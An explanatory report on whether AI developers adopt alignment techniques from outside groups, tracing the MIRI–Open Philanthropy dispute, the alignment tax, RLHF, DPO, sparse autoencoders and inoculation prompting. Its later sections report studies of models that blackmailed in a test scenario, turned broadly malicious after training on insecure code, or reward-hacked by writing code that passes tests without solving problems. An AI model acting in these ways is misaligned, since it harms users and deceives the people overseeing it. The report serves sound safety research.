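# Will AI developers adopt alignment techniques developed by outside organizations?

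## Daniel Dewey's doubts about MIRI's theory, and MIRI's answers

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable models. Universities, nonprofits, government bodies and smaller companies also work on alignment, but none of them decides how a developer trains its next model. An outside organization's technique makes that model safer only if the developer adopts it.

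A developer can take up outside work in several ways. Its staff may cite a paper, reproduce the result, or use the ideas in the company's own research, for example to design an experiment or analyse a trained model. The company may also use the technique to train, test or deploy a model that it releases. Only this last use is adoption. Developers can cite a paper hundreds of times without changing anything they sell.

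In 2017, staff of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, had an early and unusually explicit argument with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about whether theory from outside organizations would help the builders of advanced AI. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose staff had written about alignment since about 2001.

### Highly reliable agent design

MIRI's theoretical programme was called highly reliable agent design (HRAD). It is part of agent foundations, the wider mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they should act. HRAD researchers wanted a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, setting aside efficiency. For example, they asked how an agent should choose if other agents can predict its choice, and how it can trust a successor more powerful than itself.

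Another HRAD problem is logical uncertainty. In Go, the rules and the position on the board together settle which player wins with perfect play. A program that knows both still has to guess the winner, because working through all the continuations would take too long. Standard probability theory can't represent such guesses, because it requires a reasoner who is certain of the premises to be just as certain of everything that follows from them. MIRI's best-known result on this problem, the 2016 logical induction paper, presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm treats the probabilities as market prices and guarantees that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. It is far too slow for practical use.

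### From 25% to 10%

In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000 to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about its research. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained the reservations more fully in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write a detailed case for highly reliable agent design (HRAD). They did not produce one that persuaded them or seemed to capture MIRI's views, so he used a simpler one instead.

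The argument is that advanced AI will have a huge impact, and that beyond some level of capability people may be unable to intervene. On this view, designers need a satisfying account of how such a system should reason before they build it, because without one they will make many mistakes, and even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment. Dewey accepted much of this. He agreed that the existing formal theories were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced system if they had no description of how it works that gave them confidence in it. But he doubted that HRAD would provide that description.

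Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at about 25%, with a question mark after the figure. He had looked for cases where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it, and had found none. The theories closest to HRAD are AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, and Solomonoff induction, the theory of prediction it is based on. Neither seemed to have been applied in real systems, although two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work. A practical system could at best approximate such an ideal, and the approximation might take too many resources or lose the ideal's attractive properties, though Dewey had gathered no evidence on this. He also suspected that an engineer could describe a neural network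 as an approximation of Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing about how the network might fail.

Much of the 25% rested on the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017. So far the two look similar. The leading models of 2026 are neural networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. By Dewey's own reasoning, the figure should now be lower. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), his colleagues' advisers had already agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years.

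Dewey next considered that few AI researchers championed HRAD, which brought him to about 20%. His main evidence was a review that Open Philanthropy organized in 2016, in which seven computer science professors, one graduate student and the organization's own technical advisers assessed five MIRI papers. Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other technical work, though some advisers thought versions of it could have significant value. MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable on the whole, meaning that its author either agreed with them or thought that settling the disagreement would take a longer conversation.

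MIRI stood outside academia and its staff did not write like academics, but Dewey thought this explained only part of the cool reception. The reviewers had described the papers accurately, and some found one paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, novel and impressive. Other MIRI topics had also attracted outside researchers, such as those at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, who were publishing on corrigibility, the design of systems that accept correction. But Dewey also gave a counterexample to his own inference. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had embraced it. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication for this, which suggests that good outside work can go unused for years.

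A commenter under the post objected to the choice of judges. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers on the MIRI grant were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and all of them either came from machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Two of them worked at OpenAI, which had also received a grant, and the commenter saw no sign that HRAD researchers had given that grant comparable scrutiny. Another participant replied that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had begun by pursuing MIRI's approach. The first commenter then listed about eight people who did know it well.

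The objection is reasonable if the review is meant to settle whether HRAD is good theory. But the advisers' leanings make the review more informative about adoption, because the advisers belonged to the community that would have to use the theory. Amodei went on to run Anthropic, and Olah was one of its founders. Their lack of enthusiasm in 2016 is limited evidence of how researchers inside a developer would receive HRAD.

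Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a further $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. Part of its explanation, quoted in MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), was that a machine-learning researcher had reviewed the logical induction work very positively. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated this researcher as outstanding. The review weakens Dewey's claim that able researchers saw little in HRAD, but it does not show that any of them had a use for it.

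Dewey's last reduction, to about 10%, came from comparing HRAD with the alternatives. He favoured training a system directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval, which he called learning to reason from humans. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed, and it could check with them when it was unsure. The approach suited existing machine learning, and Dewey was about 75% confident that it, or other research, was more promising than HRAD. If it worked, HRAD would add little. He acknowledged that learned reasoning might be much harder to align in systems far more capable than people, and that some piece of HRAD, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, might be a prerequisite.

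Dewey said 10% was the figure that mattered for decisions. He still wanted some HRAD research to continue, partly because hardly anyone else would fund it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size to do it.

### The missing estimate

Dewey does not give a separate probability that developers would refuse a theory they could use. His 20% is the chance that mature HRAD, with relatively little competing alignment research, "would significantly help AI researchers build aligned AI systems". On the natural reading of "help", this estimate already includes some use, because a technique can't help people who don't use it. But a theory can also help by changing how people think about a problem, without being built into any model, and "AI researchers" need not mean the staff of the leading companies.

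If HRAD can help only where it applies, Dewey's figures of 20% and 25%, taken literally, imply that an applicable theory would help about four times in five. The remaining fifth has to cover every way such a theory could fail to help, which leaves little room for developers refusing to use it. But Dewey did not intend the figures to be this precise, and he did not derive one from the other. He also treated researchers' lack of interest as evidence about the quality of the theory, not as a forecast of what they would do with a good one.

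The question of adoption came up in the comments instead. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had worked on decision theory, was comparing HRAD with Christiano's plan. Christiano preferred that aligned systems be able to compete with unaligned ones, though he said in the same thread that his approach did not strictly require it. As Wei Dai understood it, MIRI's idea was "to either convert mainstream AI research into using the same FAI design" or to gain a decisive lead in a few domains that mattered most, so its design did not need to match every rival in every domain. FAI stands for "friendly AI", an older term for aligned AI.

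The conversion route requires almost every serious developer to abandon its existing methods, while the decisive-lead route requires only one project to use the theory, and that project could have been MIRI. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes in his essay *What just happened?* (2026) that, as he understands it, MIRI did intend to build advanced AI itself, based on agent foundations. Other people who followed MIRI at the time dispute how far this describes its plans in 2016. To the extent that it was the plan, MIRI had less reason to ask what other companies would accept.

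Another commenter on Dewey's post thought that MIRI's approach and Christiano's could each, in principle, draw mainstream research away from opaque designs, but that neither was at all likely to do so. He understood MIRI to be hoping for fundamental insights, which Nate Soares, then its executive director, had compared to Judea Pearl's graphical models of cause and effect, and which would produce AI that was "just plain better". Developers would then switch out of self-interest, without needing to be persuaded. The commenter had seen no good argument that MIRI's work would lead to such AI.

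### What MIRI said the theory was for

Soares answered Dewey in the same thread. He agreed with most of the summary but changed its account of mistakes. He worried about early design choices that look small but later make a system extremely hard to align, and did not expect advanced AI to need flawless code. He compared these choices to one made in the early 1970s by the designers of the C programming language, who marked the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing its length at the start. A program that gets the end of the text wrong can read or overwrite neighbouring memory, and the choice is still a major source of security holes.

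Soares also thought a serious flaw was more likely to produce a system that didn't work, or one that was visibly misaligned and that its builders couldn't fix in reasonable time, than to cause a catastrophe. He thought it particularly hard to improvise a way of directing a system's reasoning late in development. Although he did not spell this out, if the theory guards against early mistakes, developers have to adopt it early, before they have a working product or any failure to convince them that they need it.

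Soares replied that AIXI had a poor record because it combined ideas the field already had, and so added little for anyone who knew them. His examples of useful theory were the work of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes. Machine-learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify and improve their methods, and he expected a good account of logical uncertainty to help them in a similar way. Such influence is hard to trace, because a developer may adopt a concept without ever running the algorithm that came with it.

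Two suggestions in the thread were more concrete. One commenter compared HRAD to temporal logic, which engineers use to state requirements for software in which several processes share data, and then to check the design against them. One such requirement is that a process which asks for a resource will eventually get it. Temporal logic covers only some of the software's requirements, and HRAD might likewise cover only part of an AI system. Dewey proposed testing HRAD by trying to predict how systems like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would fail, since they have to estimate the results of computations they cannot finish. A successful prediction would have given developers a reason to use the theory in their own research.

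MIRI's 2018 research update, published under Soares's name, makes a different argument. Solutions to these problems were meant to remove confusion so that future developers could see the problem clearly, not to tell anyone directly how to build an aligned system. Soares called this "deconfusion" and used infinity as an example. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not discuss infinity coherently, but a student today can, because Georg Cantor and others have since worked out the concepts. Soares said that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not meant to.

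MIRI had also begun a more ambitious search for new foundations for optimization, designed from the start to be transparent, as an alternative to gradient descent. Its researchers were not trying to beat existing methods on speed, efficiency or ease of deployment, so a developer that adopted the result would have had to replace the core of its training process for the sake of alignment alone.

In the same update, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless its staff explicitly decided to release them. He said that explaining half-formed ideas took time away from research and that few outsiders seemed to benefit from the explanations. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely in closed sessions, where they did not have to consider whether each new idea was safe to share.

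The remaining reason concerned what developers might do with a successful theory, and Soares explained it with two examples. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds so that the user knows how large the error can be, but it does not make computations faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, he wanted to spread them as widely as possible and encourage AI developers to adopt them. Probability theory cannot classify images by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Insights like that might speed up the construction of dangerous systems. Since nobody could tell in advance which kind a new idea would be, he preferred to delay, possibly for a very long time.

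This worry is coherent, but it conflicts with the aim of helping future developers. Developers cannot cite or reproduce unpublished results, and they can use them only if MIRI shares them privately. Soares knew that the findings would eventually have to reach AI developers, and that releasing them later would leave others less time to build on them. He expected the ideas to become simple enough to spread quickly, as Michael Faraday's notes on electricity did once James Clerk Maxwell had turned them into equations. But by Soares's own account, Maxwell could do this because he had read Faraday's work. Until the ideas were ready, MIRI would consider sharing them with a project that approached it, if that project had a commitment to the common good, a suitable attitude to security and a strong interest in deconfusion. The plan relied on a developer that already wanted the theory. MIRI, which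 later turned to policy work, had stopped seeing it as its job to create that demand.

### The argument in 2026

By 2026 it had become less likely that anyone would build an advanced AI from MIRI's principles, and the dispute had shifted to whether agent foundations could help align neural networks. Ngo thinks it could. In his view, both MIRI and Christiano had treated a deep understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build aligned AI from scratch. Christiano's term "prosaic" AI, meaning AI built with known methods and without new insight into the nature of intelligence, encouraged people to see such understanding as part of a different project. Ngo traces the mistake to the idea that developers first build a system and then align it. In practice they would apply alignment techniques throughout development, and they could use a deep theory to align a network that they otherwise train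 in the ordinary way.

This version requires much less change from a developer than MIRI's replacement for gradient descent did, since the company could keep its training methods and add to them. It also partly addresses Dewey's first doubt, because the theory no longer has to describe the whole system. But Ngo argues only that such a technique is possible, and does not describe one that a developer could try.

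An early contributor to agent foundations, whose main result is credited in a well-known paper on cooperation between programs, disagreed with Ngo in the discussion of Ngo's retrospective on the field. The contributor loves the subject as mathematics and philosophy but sees little connection to aligning the AI systems now in development. Another commenter suspected that intelligence is too complicated for theories as clean as those of physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Isaac Newton or life before Charles Darwin, and that a subject nobody understands looks just like an irreducibly messy one.

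We can't tell from the history of science which of the two this is, and a working technique would be stronger evidence. One participant with some sympathy for theory named several lines of research that she thought were making real progress, including early work on a game theory for many agents and work that uses causal graphs to define what an agent is. She added that none of it was ready for use in actual AI systems. Ngo was happy to count both the game theory and the causal graph work as agent foundations.

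## What a safety technique costs a developer, and what follows

By Dewey's figures, developers were unlikely to refuse a technique that worked. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on the MIRI grant and was working at OpenAI by 2017, thought a technique's disadvantages could make them refuse it. He pointed out that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system, for example by building a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much they have to give up.

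### Christiano's argument

Developers compete, so if a safety technique makes a system weaker or more expensive, a developer that uses it falls behind one that doesn't, and the most capable systems come from whoever accepts the most risk. Governments could remove this disadvantage by requiring everyone to use the technique. Christiano expected this to be hard within one country and harder between countries, because a country that held back its own industry might lose its lead to a less careful one. He thought society could tolerate some loss of efficiency, but that a greater loss would make an agreement harder to reach. He therefore wanted researchers to look for techniques that developers would use without an agreement.

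Christiano set three requirements for an alignment technique. It should be secure, meaning that no input, even one chosen by an adversary, leads the system to try to hurt its users. Researchers have to support this with an argument as well as tests. It should be competitive, meaning that the aligned system is about as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build by any means. It should also be scalable, meaning that it keeps working as the underlying learning methods become more powerful. Otherwise, researchers have the added work of finding a replacement for each new generation of models.

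He admitted that there might be no technique that satisfies all three. But he thought it was practical to insist on competitiveness, because researchers can usually tell whether a technique is plausibly competitive but find it very hard to tell how uncompetitive the others are. His standard also rules out techniques that force developers to give up particular methods, such as MIRI's proposed alternative to gradient descent.

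### The alignment tax

Researchers call the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* explains that if the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other extreme, aligning the system destroys all of its performance.

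Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, divides the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the money and labour that go into the alignment work, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. He measures the performance tax by the extra computing the aligned model needs to make up its loss. If the unaligned model reaches some level of performance at a computing cost of U, and the aligned model reaches the same level at a cost of A, the tax is:

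T = 100% × (A − U) / U

For example, if the aligned model always has to write two answers and submit the better one to keep up, the tax is 100%.

An example with invented numbers shows why a small tax can matter. Two developers have equally good models. Each spends $100 on computing to complete a batch of programming tasks and charges $120 for the batch. One developer adopts a safety technique that raises its computing cost to $112 for work of the same quality. The tax is 12%, but it cuts the developer's margin by 60%, from $20 to $8. The developer could restore its margin by charging $132, but its customers can buy the same work from the other developer for $120. If both had to use the technique, both could charge $132 without losing customers to each other.

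Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through an API can switch to another very easily. He noted that OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and that these competitors were more widely used. But he said this was only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways. A safety technique can also reduce a monopolist's revenue, by making its model less useful or delaying its release.

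Development taxes are easier to bear. Leike roughly guessed that OpenAI's first large alignment effort on a language model cost 5–20% as much as developing the model, and he thought most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. Such a cost becomes a smaller share of the budget as models grow, as Christiano hoped alignment costs in general would. An outside organization can also cover part of it by doing the research and publishing the code, but it can't cover the performance tax, which the developer incurs with every answer the model gives.

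### Objections to relying on cheap techniques

In the comments on *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Wei Dai doubted that an approach based on human approval could stay competitive. If a human overseer forbids the AI to use a powerful but opaque and possibly dangerous method, a rival whose overseer doesn't care about safety, or who has no overseer, can let its AI use the method and get ahead. Christiano described a similar difficulty in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. If an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow, people can either approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

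Another commenter on Dewey's post had a strong intuition that safety would continue to reduce performance a great deal. In that case, he thought, the only way for a careful developer to compete was to "be the front-runner", with a lead large enough that it could give some up for safety. A third participant thought that MIRI's approach had the same competitiveness problem as Christiano's, and was puzzled that MIRI did not agree. He concluded that solving global coordination was crucial.

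Christiano did not think anyone had shown that the costs would be large. In a separate exchange, he asked why people assumed that alignment would add about 100% to the cost of a system rather than 1%. He guessed that the overhead would fall as a share of the total, though he said he might be wrong because his approach had unsolved problems. He still expected agreements to become necessary eventually, even with cheap techniques. In *Handling destructive technology* (2016), he wrote that solving the technical problem was just "delaying the inevitable" need for global coordination, but would have a high impact anyway.

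### RLHF as a test

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most widely adopted alignment technique. People compare a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Leike and Dario Amodei, developed the method, so its success is not evidence that developers adopt outside work, but it is a good test of how cost affects adoption.

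OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a language model that continues whatever text it receives, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The people OpenAI paid to judge outputs preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Leike reports that the first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and that OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data into the new training.

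These losses hardly mattered to most customers, because the original model was difficult to use for anything. Most preferred InstructGPT to an untuned model of similar size, so the performance tax was negative for most uses. The delay also shrank. OpenAI needed about nine months to take GPT-3 through the whole process, but by the time Leike wrote, it could produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing much of the data and code.

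The adoption of RLHF therefore fits only the easier half of Christiano's argument. Developers used a technique that made their product better, which is no evidence that they would use one that made it worse. RLHF also did not meet his other requirements. Leike expected it to stop working once models did tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and thought developers would then need AI systems to help evaluate them. Customers quickly notice whether a model is helpful, but they can't easily check whether its training method will still work on a much more capable successor.

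### Ngo's charge and Christiano's defence

Richard Ngo is harsher in *What just happened?*. He argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic first made language models larger and then applied RLHF to them, and that a far-sighted person who cared only about more powerful AI would have done much the same. DeepMind researchers presented the chatbot Sparrow as alignment work, and it later became important for Gemini, the company's main series of models. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

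OpenAI's ChatGPT combined techniques from InstructGPT with much of the code of WebGPT, a web-browsing model that its developers had also justified partly as alignment research. ChatGPT's launch in 2022 brought many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano, Leike and others had described RLHF as a first step towards overseeing systems whose work people cannot judge without help, but Ngo thinks the next step rarely followed.

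Ngo quotes two arguments Christiano has made in defense of his work on RLHF. The first is that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations, without RLHF. The second is that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, so progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake.

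Ngo answers the first argument with the InstructGPT comparison. He treats the larger model as one that OpenAI had already trained on examples of good answers, which would make the result a direct test of RLHF against imitation. But Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, describes the larger model as the base version of GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt. If Leike is right, the comparison doesn't separate the two methods, because InstructGPT's training included imitation as well as RLHF. Ngo also cites Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which by his account did not go through RLHF and produced "fairly unhinged outputs". This suggests that RLHF made chatbots easier to sell, but one product isn't enough evidence to tell how much.

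Ngo has the better case on the second argument. Work done early usually lets people do more later, and Christiano expects AI's contribution to AI research to build up gradually, so early progress should compound. Speeding up one input, such as better training methods, reduces later progress only if another input, such as the supply of chips, limits overall progress. Ngo observes that people concerned with safety have found reasons to speed up nearly every input. He is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power, but he doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

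The dispute matters to outside organizations because the features that make developers likely to adopt a technique, such as low cost and usefulness, can also make it accelerate AI. Soares had kept MIRI's results private partly to avoid this. An organization cannot control which products developers build with a method it has published.

### MIRI turns to governments

MIRI stopped relying on alignment research as its main plan. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. According to MIRI (2024), its staff spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting some research on a smaller scale and writing up their views, and in 2023 they adopted three objectives: policy, communications and research. They expected research to have a lower priority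 than the other two.

MIRI's policy objective is an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people, until researchers understand such systems far better and governments can keep them away from malicious or careless users. Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. If governments would not accept a ban yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. Under such a policy, a developer's willingness to accept an alignment tax matters much less, since governments would stop the training regardless.

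MIRI gave reasons for this other than developers ignoring its theory. It thought the whole alignment field, including its own researchers, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and was very unlikely to catch up in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which suggested that less time remained. The public and policymakers were also more receptive than MIRI had predicted. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened a US Senate forum by asking the participants how likely they thought a doomsday caused by AI was. Until shortly before, MIRI had considered an international agreement so difficult that it had more hope in a technical solution.

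So the main doubt was whether anyone would find a technique in time, and MIRI did not discuss whether developers would use it. A halt addresses both problems, though, because it gives researchers more time and removes the advantage a developer gains by skipping safety work.

One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted more of it to be empirical and to support work such as safety standards. She also expected more impact from influencing decision makers at the AI companies, and from building a scientific consensus about the risks, than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years. Nobody else in the document argues that developers are worth persuading. A commenter objected to the pessimism about research, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original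 approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions.

In September 2025 MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, took their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for an international halt.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also promote safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt safety methods that Anthropic has published and match its practices to attract staff. He asks new employees who came because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people do this. If he is right, a safety measure can bring a developer benefits that offset its cost. He concedes that the strategy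 works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had also paused training for two weeks, but that followed a hack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn, 2026).

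Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic lost by pausing pretraining for six weeks. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

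The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous AI. Its model gave a median of only two to three days, because research and development continued in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher. Anthropic had also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. If it kept doing this while AI took over more of the research, the group expected the full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later. These estimates cover only timing, not whether the extra six weeks made the next model better aligned, which was part of Anthropic's reason for the delay.

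The case shows that a developer will sometimes accept a cost that its rivals have not accepted. It is weaker evidence that developers will adopt outside techniques, since Anthropic chose the measure itself and can end it at any time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, though he wants laws that slow all the leading companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions. Anthropic has accepted much of this. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said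 a pause would hold only if the other leading developers joined and could credibly show they had slowed down.

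## Alignment methods from outside that developers have used

The best evidence that a developer has used an outside method comes from its own papers and system cards, the safety reports published with new models. They document at least one clear case, Meta's use of a training method from Stanford University. Other cases are harder to classify because developers and outside researchers worked on the same idea at about the same time.

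### A cheaper way to train on preferences

RLHF depends on a separate scoring model and on a reinforcement learning stage that takes a lot of compute and is hard to keep stable. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed that developers could do without both by using their method, direct preference optimization (DPO).

Besides rewarding high-scoring answers, RLHF penalizes a model for drifting too far from the model it started as. For any way of scoring answers, there is an exact formula for the model that strikes the best balance between the two. The Stanford researchers rearranged this formula so that it gives an answer's score in terms of the model's own probabilities. One term in the score is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the question, so it cancels out when two answers to the same question are compared. Training can then work directly on pairs of answers,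 by minimizing:

L = −log σ(β log(p₁/q₁) − β log(p₂/q₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers under the model being trained, and q₁ and q₂ are their probabilities under the starting model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the starting model. L falls when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one.

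The researchers tested DPO on models with up to about six billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the usual form of RLHF. Meta then used DPO to train its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, and reported that on large models it needed less compute than the usual reinforcement learning algorithm and gave better results, especially at following instructions.

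Meta faced no alignment tax because DPO needed less compute than the older method and worked better. But DPO uses the same human comparisons as RLHF, so it doesn't help with tasks that people can't judge.

### Finding features inside a model

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers use to examine a trained model. A single unit in the model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The autoencoder rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands or millions. Researchers train it to reconstruct the original activity accurately while using as few features as possible. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as deception or legal language.

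Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, a London startup, published early results with this method in December 2022. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit EleutherAI and other outside organizations, applied it to small language models in September 2023. Anthropic's interpretability team published its own version a few weeks later. The outside researchers had built on Anthropic's 2022 work on how networks store more features than they have units, so both groups contributed to the idea.

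Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how the company uses the method on a model it sells. Staff compared an early version of the model with the final one and inspected the ten features whose activity had grown most on each of several tests. On a test where the model could resort to blackmail, a feature for storytelling had become much more active. Anthropic thought the model might increasingly be treating such scenarios as low-stakes fiction, but said the significance of the trend was unclear. If so, good behaviour on the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Staff also monitored selected features during reinforcement learning and saw no substantial increase in those for deception or for awareness of being tested.

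Anthropic's use of the technique to test a released model counts as adoption. It is only weak evidence that developers adopt outside work, because Anthropic had its own team developing the same tool.

### Emergent misalignment

Developers can also use a finding without using any technique that came with it. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, most of them at nonprofits and universities, trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, such as by saying that AI should enslave people. It gave bad answers to a set of selected questions about a fifth of the time. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

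OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect a few months later. Using sparse autoencoders, they traced much of it to a feature that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could reverse it. On this report's scale of uptake, this counts as studying outside work. Anthropic looked for a similar effect in the kind of training it uses itself, where the likely cause is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Anthropic's researchers found that a model that learned to do this could also become misaligned in other ways.

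### Inoculation prompting

To remedy this problem, Anthropic recommends inoculation prompting, which two groups described in October 2025 in papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit, and at University College London, McGill University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The paper by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme. This group included two Anthropic employees and researchers from Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

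The method is to ask for the bad behaviour during training. Suppose a set of training examples teaches a model to solve programming problems but also to cheat on the tests. The developer puts an instruction to cheat in each example, trains the model as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The trained model cheats much less than one trained on the same examples without the instruction.

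In the simplest demonstration of the effect, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capitals. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model learned to answer in English, often still in capitals. In a second test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding the instruction to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

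They then studied emergent misalignment. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in models trained on three different sets of examples, including the insecure code. The models still learned to write insecure code, because the instruction targeted only the broader malice. For the insecure code, a more specific instruction describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a closely matched version that left out the errors did not work.

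Both groups favour the explanation that training changes a model only as much as it needs to fit the examples. If an instruction already makes the model behave badly, the bad examples match what it would do anyway, so training on them changes its general behaviour little. Wichers and colleagues found support for this in four settings, where instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training usually protected the model better. The correlation was noisy, but developers can use it to compare candidate instructions without training a model with each one.

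The method requires the developer to know in advance which behaviour to guard against. Wichers and colleagues found that the trained model sometimes complied more readily with harmful requests, and that longer training sometimes weakened the protection. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out the broader misalignment in a protected model, and they could not explain why.

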